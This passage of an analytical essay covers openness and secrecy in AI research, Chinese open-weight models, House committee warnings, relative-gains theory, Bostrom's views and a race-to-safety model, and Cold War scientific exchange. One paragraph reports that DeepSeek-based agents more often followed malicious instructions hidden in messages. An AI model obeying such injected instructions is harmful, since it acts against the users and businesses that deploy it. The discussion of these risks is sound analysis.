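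Mathematicians can also reuse the proof's new construction. But OpenAI withheld how it built the system that found the construction, so a rival developer learns mainly that such a system is possible. A laboratory can announce a result without publishing the evidence, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026 when they withheld their methods for attacking widely used cryptography.

Published weights are more useful to other developers, who can improve the model after its release. Jin and colleagues compared the test scores of 189 official American and Chinese open models with those of 1,792 versions adapted by others. Among models of similar size, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones, and the improvement was largest for small models. The comparison somewhat overstates the quality of the adapted versions. One Qwen model had 207 variants, and with that many,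 part of the best score on any given test will come from luck or from training aimed at that test.

### How the leading American laboratories closed

For about a decade, technology companies attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made secrecy more valuable. By February 2024, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, the top AI companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

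Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had been one of the most prolific publishers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had made papers harder to release, with stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) recounts that seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper the aim was to protect the company's lead. The Financial Times also reported a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that the company considered strategic.

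The best open models trail the best closed ones by only three to five months, so competitors may have reached the same level by another route by the time a six-month embargo ends. The delay would still hinder university researchers somewhat, because they learn from the explanation as well as from the finished model.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, called the change the end of an era of openness. She doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily. Iris.ai builds AI for scientific research, so she has an interest in other companies' openness that the seven scientists did not have.

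The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models, on subjects such as training data, steps to reduce risks and effects on the economy. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) gives an average score of 40 for 13 companies, down from 58 in 2024. Meta fell from 60 to 31 after releasing its Llama 4 model without a technical report, and the French company Mistral fell from 55 to 18.

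The fall in the average overstates the change. The researchers revised their criteria for 2025 and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. If the other two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, got 30 each, then the remaining nine companies averaged 48, and the four additions account for nearly half of the drop. The rankings are better evidence because every company is scored on the same criteria in a given year. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI were first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025.

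Not every American company has become secretive. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the data. But IBM does not compete to build the most capable models, so it loses less by disclosing its methods.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now withhold the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the length of training for several of their largest recent models. The parameter counts that Stanford HAI collects have therefore stayed near a trillion for three years, although the actual counts have probably kept growing.

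Outsiders can still estimate how much computing a model's training took. Epoch AI does this from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the model's design and the amount of training data. If a company discloses none of these, Epoch AI can estimate the figure from the model's test scores. Estimates based on scores can't show which country's developers get more ability out of the same amount of computing, because they already assume how much computing a given score takes. Stanford HAI finds that American models use more computing than Chinese ones but cannot fully confirm this for recent years, since the American companies don't report their figures.

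### What start-ups publish

John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford University, examined publishing by AI "unicorns", private start-ups worth more than $1 billion. He and his colleagues posted the results as a preprint in July 2026. Celina Zhao described them in a news article for *Science*, and Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* reproduces her article.

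The team identified all 317 AI unicorns that had existed between 1998 and 2025. They then searched for papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author, positions that usually go to whoever did most of the work and whoever led it. They found 2,077 publications, and more than half of the companies had none. In 2025 the start-ups together accounted for about one in 1,000 AI papers.

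The top 5% of companies, about 16 of them, received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, only eight of roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers counted.

Start-ups based in China consistently published more than those in the United States. Megvii, a Chinese computer vision company, was second to OpenAI in citations. This fits the general picture that Chinese companies are more open, but the difference may also reflect the kinds of work start-ups do in each country. Computer vision researchers have long published at conferences, so a country with several large vision companies would produce more papers even if its companies were no more open than others.

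The study's numbers are less informative about frontier laboratories than they appear, because the study excludes blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce models and release code. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, calls this the "blogification" of research. The study also excludes established companies such as Google, Meta and Alibaba, so it counts neither the Transformer paper nor the reports on Qwen. A start-up may have no papers because it has done no research worth publishing, rather than because it is hiding something. It may, for example, sell a customer-service program built on somebody else's model.

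Start-ups have good reasons to keep any discoveries secret. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas points out that a drug company can publish a discovery and protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies gain little from disclosure. Google patented parts of the Transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta doubts that anyone pays Google for it.

Ioannidis, an early critic of the fraudulent blood-testing start-up Theranos, objects that outsiders cannot judge a company's claims without published evidence. The comparison with Theranos is weaker for companies that sell access to a language model, because customers can test the model themselves, although they cannot check claims about safety or energy use by typing questions. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worries that AI research can speed up dangerous capabilities whether companies publish it or keep it secret.

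### Chinese open weights and American policy

Leading Chinese companies publish the weights of models that American companies would sell access to. In 2024 Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family. Two successful start-ups, Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), at first released some models openly and kept others closed, then became more open.

These companies are much less open about how they train their models. The transparency index describes both Alibaba and DeepSeek as "quite opaque". DeepSeek has explained many of its methods in papers, including one on R1 in *Nature*, but a company that explains its methods well can still score badly for withholding information about data, risks and energy use. According to the index, Alibaba and DeepSeek disclosed no key information about environmental impact, and nor did OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

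Jin and colleagues looked for a link between American restrictions and Chinese interest in open AI. They used GitHub records of "forks", the copies of a code repository that programmers make for their own use. They chose four policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip-making, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For the weeks around each event, they calculated the average number of forks per repository and subtracted the average for the week before the event.

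Forks, or copies, of repositories related to language models rose by 0.143 per repository per week in the group associated with China, or about one extra copy a week for every seven repositories. The increase in the group associated with the United States was 0.012, or about one for every 83.

The researchers describe this as an association between American policy and Chinese behaviour. There are several reasons not to read it as proof that the policy caused the copying.

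They could not see which country a programmer was in, so they inferred it from the time of day, counting forks up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records normally use Universal Time. On that clock, the Chinese group covers 18 hours of the day, including the whole European working day and the morning in New York, while the American group covers only New York's afternoon and early evening. If forks were spread evenly through the day, the longer period would by itself make the Chinese increase about three times as large as the American one. The actual ratio was about twelve to one, so the longer period does not explain the whole difference, but some of the programmers counted as Chinese were certainly in Europe or America.

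The result also depends on the baseline. The American government announced the October 2022 controls on the last day of China's National Day holiday, which had begun on 1 October. If the baseline was the seven days before the announcement, many Chinese programmers were not working that week, and copying would have risen the following week whatever the United States had done. But Jin and colleagues also compared the changes with those in repositories unrelated to language models, which should remove much of any holiday effect.

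That comparison cannot remove the effect of other AI news. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the December rules. A successful Chinese model would make Chinese programmers more interested in language-model code even without new rules.

The gap between the two groups was widest around the events that directly limited access to computing, which supports a causal reading. If programmers were reacting to the loss of chips, the gap would be smaller around the CHIPS Act, which mainly paid for factories. But four events are too few to establish that American policy caused the copying. Even if it did, that would not explain why Alibaba or DeepSeek published weights, because the companies made that decision, not the programmers who fork their code.

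Jin and colleagues also found that, after the 2022 controls, the number of papers on getting more from limited computing power grew faster in China than in the United States. But they compared numbers of papers, not shares of each country's output. Suppose that 10% of each country's AI papers are always about efficiency. If China's total grows from 1,000 to 2,000 while the American total grows from 1,000 to 1,200, China gains 80 more efficiency papers than the United States without any change of emphasis. China's total AI output did grow much faster in these years, so the finding is weaker evidence of a shift toward efficiency than it seems.

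### Scientists' use of Chinese models

Published weights matter to science only if scientists use them. Dunivin found 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors used language models in their research, not just as writing aids. He separated papers that used one family of models from those that used several. Authors who compare many models will include most of the well-known ones, so a paper that uses only one family is better evidence of its authors' preferences.

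Among papers that used a single model family, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Qwen's share reached 22.0%. The share for Meta's Llama, the leading American open family, peaked at 12.0% in 2025 and then fell to 8.6%. Among papers that used several families, Qwen had almost caught up with GPT, at 62.1% to 64.6%.

Dunivin's data count against the idea that these changes happened because scientists came to value openness, even though a downloaded model lets them rerun an experiment on exactly the same version years later. Researchers at Chinese institutions preferred Chinese models, which were also open. If they had chosen Qwen because it was open, they should also have chosen Llama and other foreign open models more often than researchers elsewhere. After adjustment for date and field, they used non-Chinese open models in 15.0% of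 their single-family papers in 2026, compared with 18.5% for papers with no observed link to China.

Dunivin could not tell whether price, performance, language or institutional support caused this preference. His comparison by country is also limited because he knew the country of the first or last author's institution for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen. He notes that the missing institutions are concentrated among recent papers whose authors have Chinese names, so the real difference between China and elsewhere may be larger than he measured.

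Open-weight models' share of single-family papers in this part of the data rose by 23.1 percentage points between 2023 and 2026. Papers by researchers with no observed link to China still accounted for 9.2 of those points.

### Why companies give models away

Training a good model is expensive, so a company needs a reason to let competitors download it. The usual explanations are generosity, resilience and market strategy.

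Generosity, broadly defined, probably plays some part. Many researchers like to share their work, and a laboratory that publishes can attract people who want recognition. President Xi has also presented open-source AI as a benefit to the world. But a company that mainly wanted to help science would have little reason to hide its training data, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are about as secretive about theirs as their closed competitors are.

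Resilience is the ability to keep working when a foreign supplier cuts off access. Jin and colleagues found three aims in Chinese policy documents on openness: getting more people to build on shared technology, setting common standards, and becoming technologically self-reliant. Their example is Huawei, which developed the open operating system OpenHarmony after American restrictions limited its access to parts of Google's Android. A hospital in Chengdu that runs Qwen on its own computers does not depend on an account that an American company could close.

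This explains the Chinese government's support for open models better than it explains a company's decision to publish them. The hospital would be just as safe from American decisions if it paid Alibaba for a closed model. Resilience benefits the country, and a company will consider it mainly when the government rewards it for doing so. The government has ways to do this, since the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.

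Companies also have commercial reasons to release their models openly. Ngor Luong, an analyst at a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, and improvements lead to wider use. According to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), people had made over 100,000 models derived from Qwen by March 2026, the largest such collection on Hugging Face. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, also runs a large cloud business, and companies that have built on Qwen are natural customers for it. Dunivin adds that a free model can weaken established competitors that charge for theirs.

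A company that gives away a model's weights loses sales it could have made by running the model for customers. It loses fewer if it is short of chips, because it could not have served all those customers anyway. People who download the weights run the model on their own chips. The chip controls may therefore have encouraged open releases by reducing the sales lost, even if programmers' forks are poor evidence of this.

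A company that publishes its models out of generosity would keep publishing its best work after catching up with the best American models, whereas a company that gives models away to win customers would start charging once its best model was good enough to sell, and might keep weaker models free to attract developers. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and did not release the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Withholding the weights is what we would expect if Alibaba had given away earlier models to win customers.

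Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. But Moonshot still publishes the weights of its best model. It is a young company that needs to become known, so it has more to gain from this than Alibaba has. Overall, market strategy best explains the companies' behaviour, and resilience is the main reason for official support. A commercial motive makes openness less dependable, because companies can stop publishing weights when doing so no longer helps their business, although they cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

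### The House chairmen's warning

American companies have adopted Chinese open models too, and some members of Congress see this as a threat. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a joint investigation begun in April. They warned that Chinese AI could follow the same path as network equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee called that equipment a direct threat to American networks. Small and rural carriers went on buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

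The investigators looked at Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses they found. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

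The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want an American programme to build open models, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The chairmen of the House committees investigating DoorDash's use of Chinese AI acknowledged in a letter to the company that Chinese models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more room for customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). Their report also concludes that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes at the same price and performance. Slashdot noted in July 2026 that American companies are generally free to use Chinese models.

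A company that downloads a model can also keep its data away from the developer. Airbnb's versions run on infrastructure in the United States, so guests' messages don't have to go to Alibaba. Airbnb's assistant would also keep working if Alibaba closed. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

A telephone network depends on its supplier for repairs and software updates for years, while a downloaded model is a file that its developer cannot alter, so the comparison with Huawei is misleading in this respect. Replacing a model should also be easier than sending crews to thousands of radio towers, and the chairmen themselves estimate that replacing models would take months. But they are right that models can be harder to find, because a programmer can adapt and rename a model, then build it into a product whose buyers never learn where the model came from.

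Running a model in the United States does not remove faults that are already in its weights. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in June 2026 that agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) based on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions (CNAS 2026). This matters for any assistant that reads messages from strangers, which may contain hidden instructions. The DeepSeek figure does not show how Airbnb's customised Qwen models would behave, but Airbnb can test that itself. The chairmen's harder problem is a fault that appears only in unusual circumstances, because ordinary tests may miss it.

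Companies are more likely to become dependent on future models than on those they already use. A company that has built its software around Qwen will want the next version, and Alibaba might charge for it or keep it closed. The cost of switching would limit what Alibaba could charge. If changing to another model took a few engineers three months, a company would leave once the extra charges exceeded their wages for that time. Competition between several Chinese developers limits prices further, although it would not help if the Chinese government restricted them all at once.

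Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security to save money. This is too sweeping, since a company whose customer data leaks will lose business. But one company has little reason to consider what would happen if thousands of others relied on the same foreign model. The argument for restrictions is therefore strong for power grids and much weaker for an app that answers questions about a holiday rental.

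Part of the American response is to publish more. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Department of Energy has started a programme of open models for science, and Nvidia and other companies have argued that American leadership depends partly on open models. These efforts start from a weak position among scientists. Google's open Gemma models accounted for 1.9% of Dunivin's single-family papers from the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS for 0.7%, though papers take time to appear and GPT-OSS was less than a year old.

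## Whether shared knowledge leads rivals to cooperate

Rivals can make heavy use of each other's research and remain hostile. Airbnb did not need Alibaba's permission to run Qwen, and a military laboratory may study another country's papers closely because it expects to fight that country.

Researchers can keep using a rival country's work even as they collaborate less with its scientists. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* reports that American and Chinese scientists across all fields wrote about 55,000 papers together in 2017 and about 45,000 in 2022. In AI, Chinese researchers kept citing and building on American work while writing fewer papers with Americans. Joint papers on "advanced neural network applications" fell by 54% over ten years. Some of that drop may only reflect changing research fashions, because joint papers on topic modelling,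 an older way of sorting texts, fell by 51%.

The Quincy paper also reports that Chinese scientists still learn from open American publications but now publish more of their own work in Chinese journals, mostly in Chinese. An American official could therefore accept that open research benefits both countries and still object that it benefits China more.

### Relative gains

The political scientist Joseph Grieco turned this kind of objection into a general theory. States live in what scholars of international relations call anarchy, meaning that no higher authority can protect them from one another. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that a state in this position worries about relative gains, or how much it benefits from a deal compared with its partner, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He expressed the state's overall benefit U as

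U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is the weight it puts on the gap between them. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies.

Suppose that publishing a new training method is worth 2 to the publisher's country and 6 to its rival, and that neither gains anything if the method stays secret. If k is the weight a state gives to its rival's larger gain, the value of publishing to that state is U = 2 − k(6 − 2) = 2 − 4k. The state publishes if k is below 0.5 and withholds the method if k is above 0.5, even though publishing would leave both countries better off.

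Grieco wrote about states, but his formula is also useful for the people and organisations within them. A university has a k close to zero, because a professor's career depends on readers, and a citation from Beijing counts as much as one from Boston. A company cares about its competitors' gains, but those competitors may be in the same city. OpenAI may worry more about Google reading a paper than about Tsinghua reading it. Its k will also be higher for knowledge of how it trains its best model than for a mathematical proof. A defence ministry has the highest k, because an adversary's gain could lead to its soldiers' deaths.

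With invented values of 0.1 for the university, 0.4 for the company and 1 for the ministry, the same paper is worth 1.6 to the university, 0.4 to the company and −2 to the ministry. The university and the company would publish it, and the ministry would try to stop them. Whether a paper is published therefore depends on who has the power to decide, and research can quickly become closed when a government takes that decision back from universities.

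The weight k can also change for a given country. Robert Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that states' concern for relative gains depends on the constraints they face. If neither country could profit from attacking the other, each would worry much less about the other gaining more.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, objected that Grieco had neglected what happens without a deal. In research, the rival might soon work out most of the method for itself, and so gain 4 even if the publisher stayed silent. Secrecy would then be worth 0 − k(4 − 0) = −4k, while publishing would still be worth 2 − 4k. Publishing is better by 2 whatever the value of k, because it adds 2 to each country's gain. A government that wants secrecy therefore has to show that secrecy would work. In AI, secrecy probably delays a rival by a few months at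 most, which may still be enough to justify it if a lead compounds or the method has an urgent military use.

Lieshout also noticed that Grieco's formula allows more cooperation than his prose. Grieco wrote that a state will refuse a deal if it expects its partner to gain more. But if a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, then U = 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state should accept. The formula is more plausible than the prose, since governments often sign trade agreements that benefit the other side more.

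### What changes with more than two countries

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, replied that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. If two states care only about the gap between them, one can gain only what the other loses, so they have nothing to agree on. When there are other competitors, two states that cooperate can both get ahead of the rest.

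For example, suppose ten countries each compare their own gain with the average gain of the other nine. One of them joins a private project that brings it 2 and its partner 6. The other nine gain 6 in total, an average of about 0.67, so U = 2 − k(0.67 − 2), or roughly 2 + 1.33k. The project is attractive at any k because the country falls behind its partner but moves ahead of the eight countries that took no part.

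With open publication, unlike this private project, all nine of the others can read the paper. If each of them gains 6, the average is 6 and the country's U is again 2 − 4k. Research that anyone can use is a public good. CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a summary of a European research project, disputes Snidal's result for such goods.

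Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the problem instead of solving it. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Snidal answered with a further proof that did not need the assumptions Grieco disliked. Even if Snidal's mathematics is right, his result gives limited reason to expect cooperation on frontier AI. He accepted that relative gains can still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate, as the United States and China do in AI. A government that fears one rival will compare itself with that rival, not with an average of nine countries. Snidal's argument applies better to ordinary commercial AI, which dozens of countries buy and sell.

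### Bostrom on what to share

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, examined whether openness in AI would be good for the world as a whole. He expected more openness to do mostly good in the short run, since it would let more people use existing techniques at little cost. He was more worried about the period just before someone builds AI far more capable than people, and his conclusions about it depend on what developers share.

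Sharing science and source code would narrow the gap between AI developers. If they all had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be close to the leader. Bostrom feared that the leader could then not pause without losing its place. Suppose a developer finishes a powerful system and needs six more months to make it safe. With a one-year lead, it can do the work and still be first, but with a three-month lead, it would have to let a less careful developer go first. The present gap of three to five months between public models is therefore too short for a six-month pause, though unreleased models may give American companies more time. A close race would also discourage safety measures that make a system less useful, such as one that, in Bostrom's example, makes an AI run a hundred times slower.

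Bostrom also thought that sharing science makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. If developers expect to share fully in those benefits even when a rival builds it first, they have less reason to hurry and more reason to cooperate. But they must believe that the sharing will continue. Bostrom pointed out that a developer could publish freely at first and stop when the danger became serious. This would avoid the worst of the race, but it would also make the early openness worthless as a promise. Companies can easily change course, as Alibaba did when it decided to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max.

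Openness about capabilities means disclosing what systems can do and what their developers expect next. Bostrom thought this would help governments and the public prepare, and help a government judge when to take control of a project. It could also make the race worse, because a developer that learns it is only slightly behind may take more risks to catch up.

Bostrom most favoured sharing safety techniques, which he called "unambiguously good" as long as they did not reveal too much else. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance, so they need outside critics more there. He also welcomed openness about goals, because competitors who know and like each other's plans have less to fear from losing.

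On this view, two rivals could share their safety methods while keeping their model designs private. In practice, it is hard to separate safety methods from methods that improve products. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for instance, began partly as safety research but also made chatbots useful enough to sell. The distinction is clearer for information about dangers. A report that a certain kind of training makes models deceptive helps other developers avoid the fault without doing much to improve their products.

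### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition affects safety. In it, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, so adding safety slows a team by an equal amount. When µ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than anything a team can gain by reducing safety.

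The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from e = 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to e = 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can benefit by changing only its own. Suppose every team knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up must go slightly below s − Δ to overtake it. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It will not bother to overtake as long as

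s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that won't provoke a challenge. This level, s, is its lead divided by the enmity between the rivals (s = Δ/e), or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.2 has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

Teams behave differently if none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

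Armstrong and colleagues also solved a middle case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

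Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Teams that can't tell whether the race is close have no reason to take a desperate risk, but one that knows it is just behind can work out exactly how much safety it must give up to win.

This is the model's best-known result, but real laboratories know a good deal about their own systems, so comparing the last two columns is a fairer test. In that comparison, knowing about rivals raises the risk from 33% to 42% in one case, lowers it from 56% to 42% in another and hardly changes it in the rest. The model therefore supports a warning about closely matched and hostile competitors more strongly than it supports a general rule that knowledge is dangerous.

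The model also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that there is one race with one winner, that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, and that all teams feel the same enmity. It also assumes that teams choose their level of safety once, without reacting to each other as the race goes on. Actual companies release new AI models every few months and have so far shared the market. Teams in the model also cannot discover a safety technique that works without slowing them down, though such discoveries are among the main things researchers could usefully publish.

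Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a race takes many rounds, and developers who ignore safety move faster at some risk to themselves. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a repeated race. They chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or had just seen their opponent choose it, and less often when they were ahead. Their position in the race and their opponent's last move predicted unsafe choices better than their general attitude to risk did. The players were not running laboratories and the analysis was exploratory, but the results fit the idea that a close race is dangerous. They also suggest that what rivals learn about each other affects how safely they act, since players took more risks after seeing an opponent do so.

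### What a binding agreement would change

If the teams could bind themselves to complete safety before learning their capabilities, the most capable team would win without any risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each would win half the time and have an expected payoff of 0.5. In the race, each would expect only 0.25, because half of its wins would end in disaster. Both teams would therefore agree to bind themselves.

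The agreement must be binding because a team can gain by cheating. If a team knows it is behind by 0.2 and its rival keeps to complete safety, it can cut its own safety to just under 0.8 and win. It then has a nearly 80% chance of success, whereas it would certainly have lost if it had kept to the agreement. An agreement therefore requires each side to learn something about the other's precautions. Armstrong and colleagues mention that secrecy about capabilities, which can make a race safer, may also make trust harder to build.

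A team that already knows it is behind has a further reason to hesitate, because with full enmity it gets nothing from the leader's success, however safe the leader is, and so gains nothing by signing. If enmity (e) is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the leader's safety in the race is 0.4 and the runner-up expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Under the agreement it would expect 0.5. A weaker country is therefore more likely to accept limits if it expects to share in the stronger one's success.

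Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing may not serve a state's own interests, because it raises the chance of a catastrophe and makes the opponent more likely to race. They therefore doubt that states face the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing usually describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is also likely to promote secrecy, which makes a public debate about the risks harder.

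The equation s = Δ/e expresses the case for and against sharing fairly precisely. Shared methods narrow the lead Δ, which makes the leader less careful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries can also build trust and so reduce enmity, e, which makes the leader more careful. If sharing halves the lead, it must also halve enmity to keep safety the same. The Cold War is the longest historical test of whether scientific exchange reduces enmity that much.

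### Scientific exchange in the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on cultural, technical and educational exchanges in January 1958, little more than a year after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolution. The two countries' science academies added their own programme in 1959. The two governments signed more science and technology agreements at the Moscow summit in May 1972, according to Becker Medical Library's *Comrades in Science*. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger promoted 11 such agreements in the early 1970s as part of détente, the easing of tension between the two countries.

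The exchanges lasted a long time but stayed small. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) reports that the academies' programme peaked in the mid-1970s at 167 person-months a year in each direction, or about 14 people working full time. American budget cuts had reduced this to 50 person-months by the early 1980s.

American scientists nevertheless gained access to Soviet colleagues, laboratories and data that they could hardly have reached otherwise. Soviet work in mathematics and theoretical physics was excellent, and visitors could see which fields the Soviet government was supporting. A 1977 review led by Carl Kaysen of Princeton University found the programme worthwhile even though Americans had probably taught more than they had learned. In Grieco's terms, the panel accepted a Soviet gain (W) larger than the American gain (V) because it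 gave little weight to the gap in basic research.

Others gave the gap more weight. *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986), a policy paper written after President Reagan revived the exchanges, criticised their "asymmetrical benefits". In a national poll in December 1963, 69% of Americans had approved of exchanging young scholars, but only 34% had favoured exchanging scientists and engineers.

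Exchanges helped the Soviet military much less than feared. A 1982 panel led by Dale Corson of Cornell University found that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, much of it useful for weapons, but that very little of it came from universities and open science. Soviet officials did give some exchange visitors intelligence tasks. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy", meaning that a country protects itself better by staying ahead than by hiding what it knows.

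This evidence is less reassuring for AI than it seems. According to the National Research Council, little sensitive technology leaked mainly because the two countries had hardly cooperated in fields of military importance. The American government refused visas, kept visitors out of certain laboratories and limited what Americans could discuss with them. The record shows that governments can safely exchange basic science while restricting weapons research, but not that exchange is safe in a field like AI, where the same methods serve both purposes.

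The exchanges also did little to end the hostility. Robert Byrnes, in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* (1976), found that the number of people exchanged followed changes in political relations by about two years. Détente began in 1969, for instance, but American participation was still close to its lowest level in 1971 and did not rise substantially until 1973. He concluded that exchanges had "reflected rather than directly affected" the major changes in relations. The timing supports him, although the exchanges may still have slowly influenced Soviet opinion. The National Research Council, whose parent academies ran many of the exchanges, thinks that contact with Western science undoubtedly contributed to the Soviet Union's eventual collapse, but its evidence that visitors were impressed is not enough to support that claim.

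Political crises repeatedly interrupted the programmes. The two governments let their general exchange agreement lapse in 1980 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. That year the American academy also suspended joint workshops in protest at the Soviet government's exile of Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and critic of the government, to Gorky. By 1985 the academy's leaders had realised that they had lost the contacts through which they might have helped persecuted scientists, and they resumed the workshops although Sakharov was still in exile.

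The academies did keep one important channel open throughout. They held an exploratory meeting on arms control in June 1981 and began regular closed talks in January 1982, when relations between the governments were very bad. By 2004 their committees had met 30 times. Scientists with weapons expertise could discuss technical questions without committing their governments, which took an interest in their conclusions. Earlier contact probably made these talks easier to arrange, but the academies started them because both feared nuclear war, and they could hold them without sharing weapons designs.

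The most successful joint research had narrow aims and partners of roughly equal skill. Partners of similar skill are likely to gain similar amounts, so the gap between their gains (W − V) is small and the relative-gains objection is much weaker. In 1985 an American government comparison rated Soviet computer science as weaker than American, while Chinese AI researchers today are close to their American counterparts. An exchange between Chinese and American AI researchers is therefore fairer than one in Soviet computing would have been. But because AI has military uses, both governments are more sensitive to gaps in gains (a higher k) than they would be in most mathematics or earth science.

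## Sanctions, conferences and visas as limits on scientific exchange

During the Cold War, the American government could control scientific exchanges by refusing visas to a small number of visitors. Exchange in AI is far larger, and much of it takes place at conferences run by private American organisations. Sanctions that the Treasury wrote mainly for banks and traders can therefore affect who may submit a paper, as they briefly did in March 2026.

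### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

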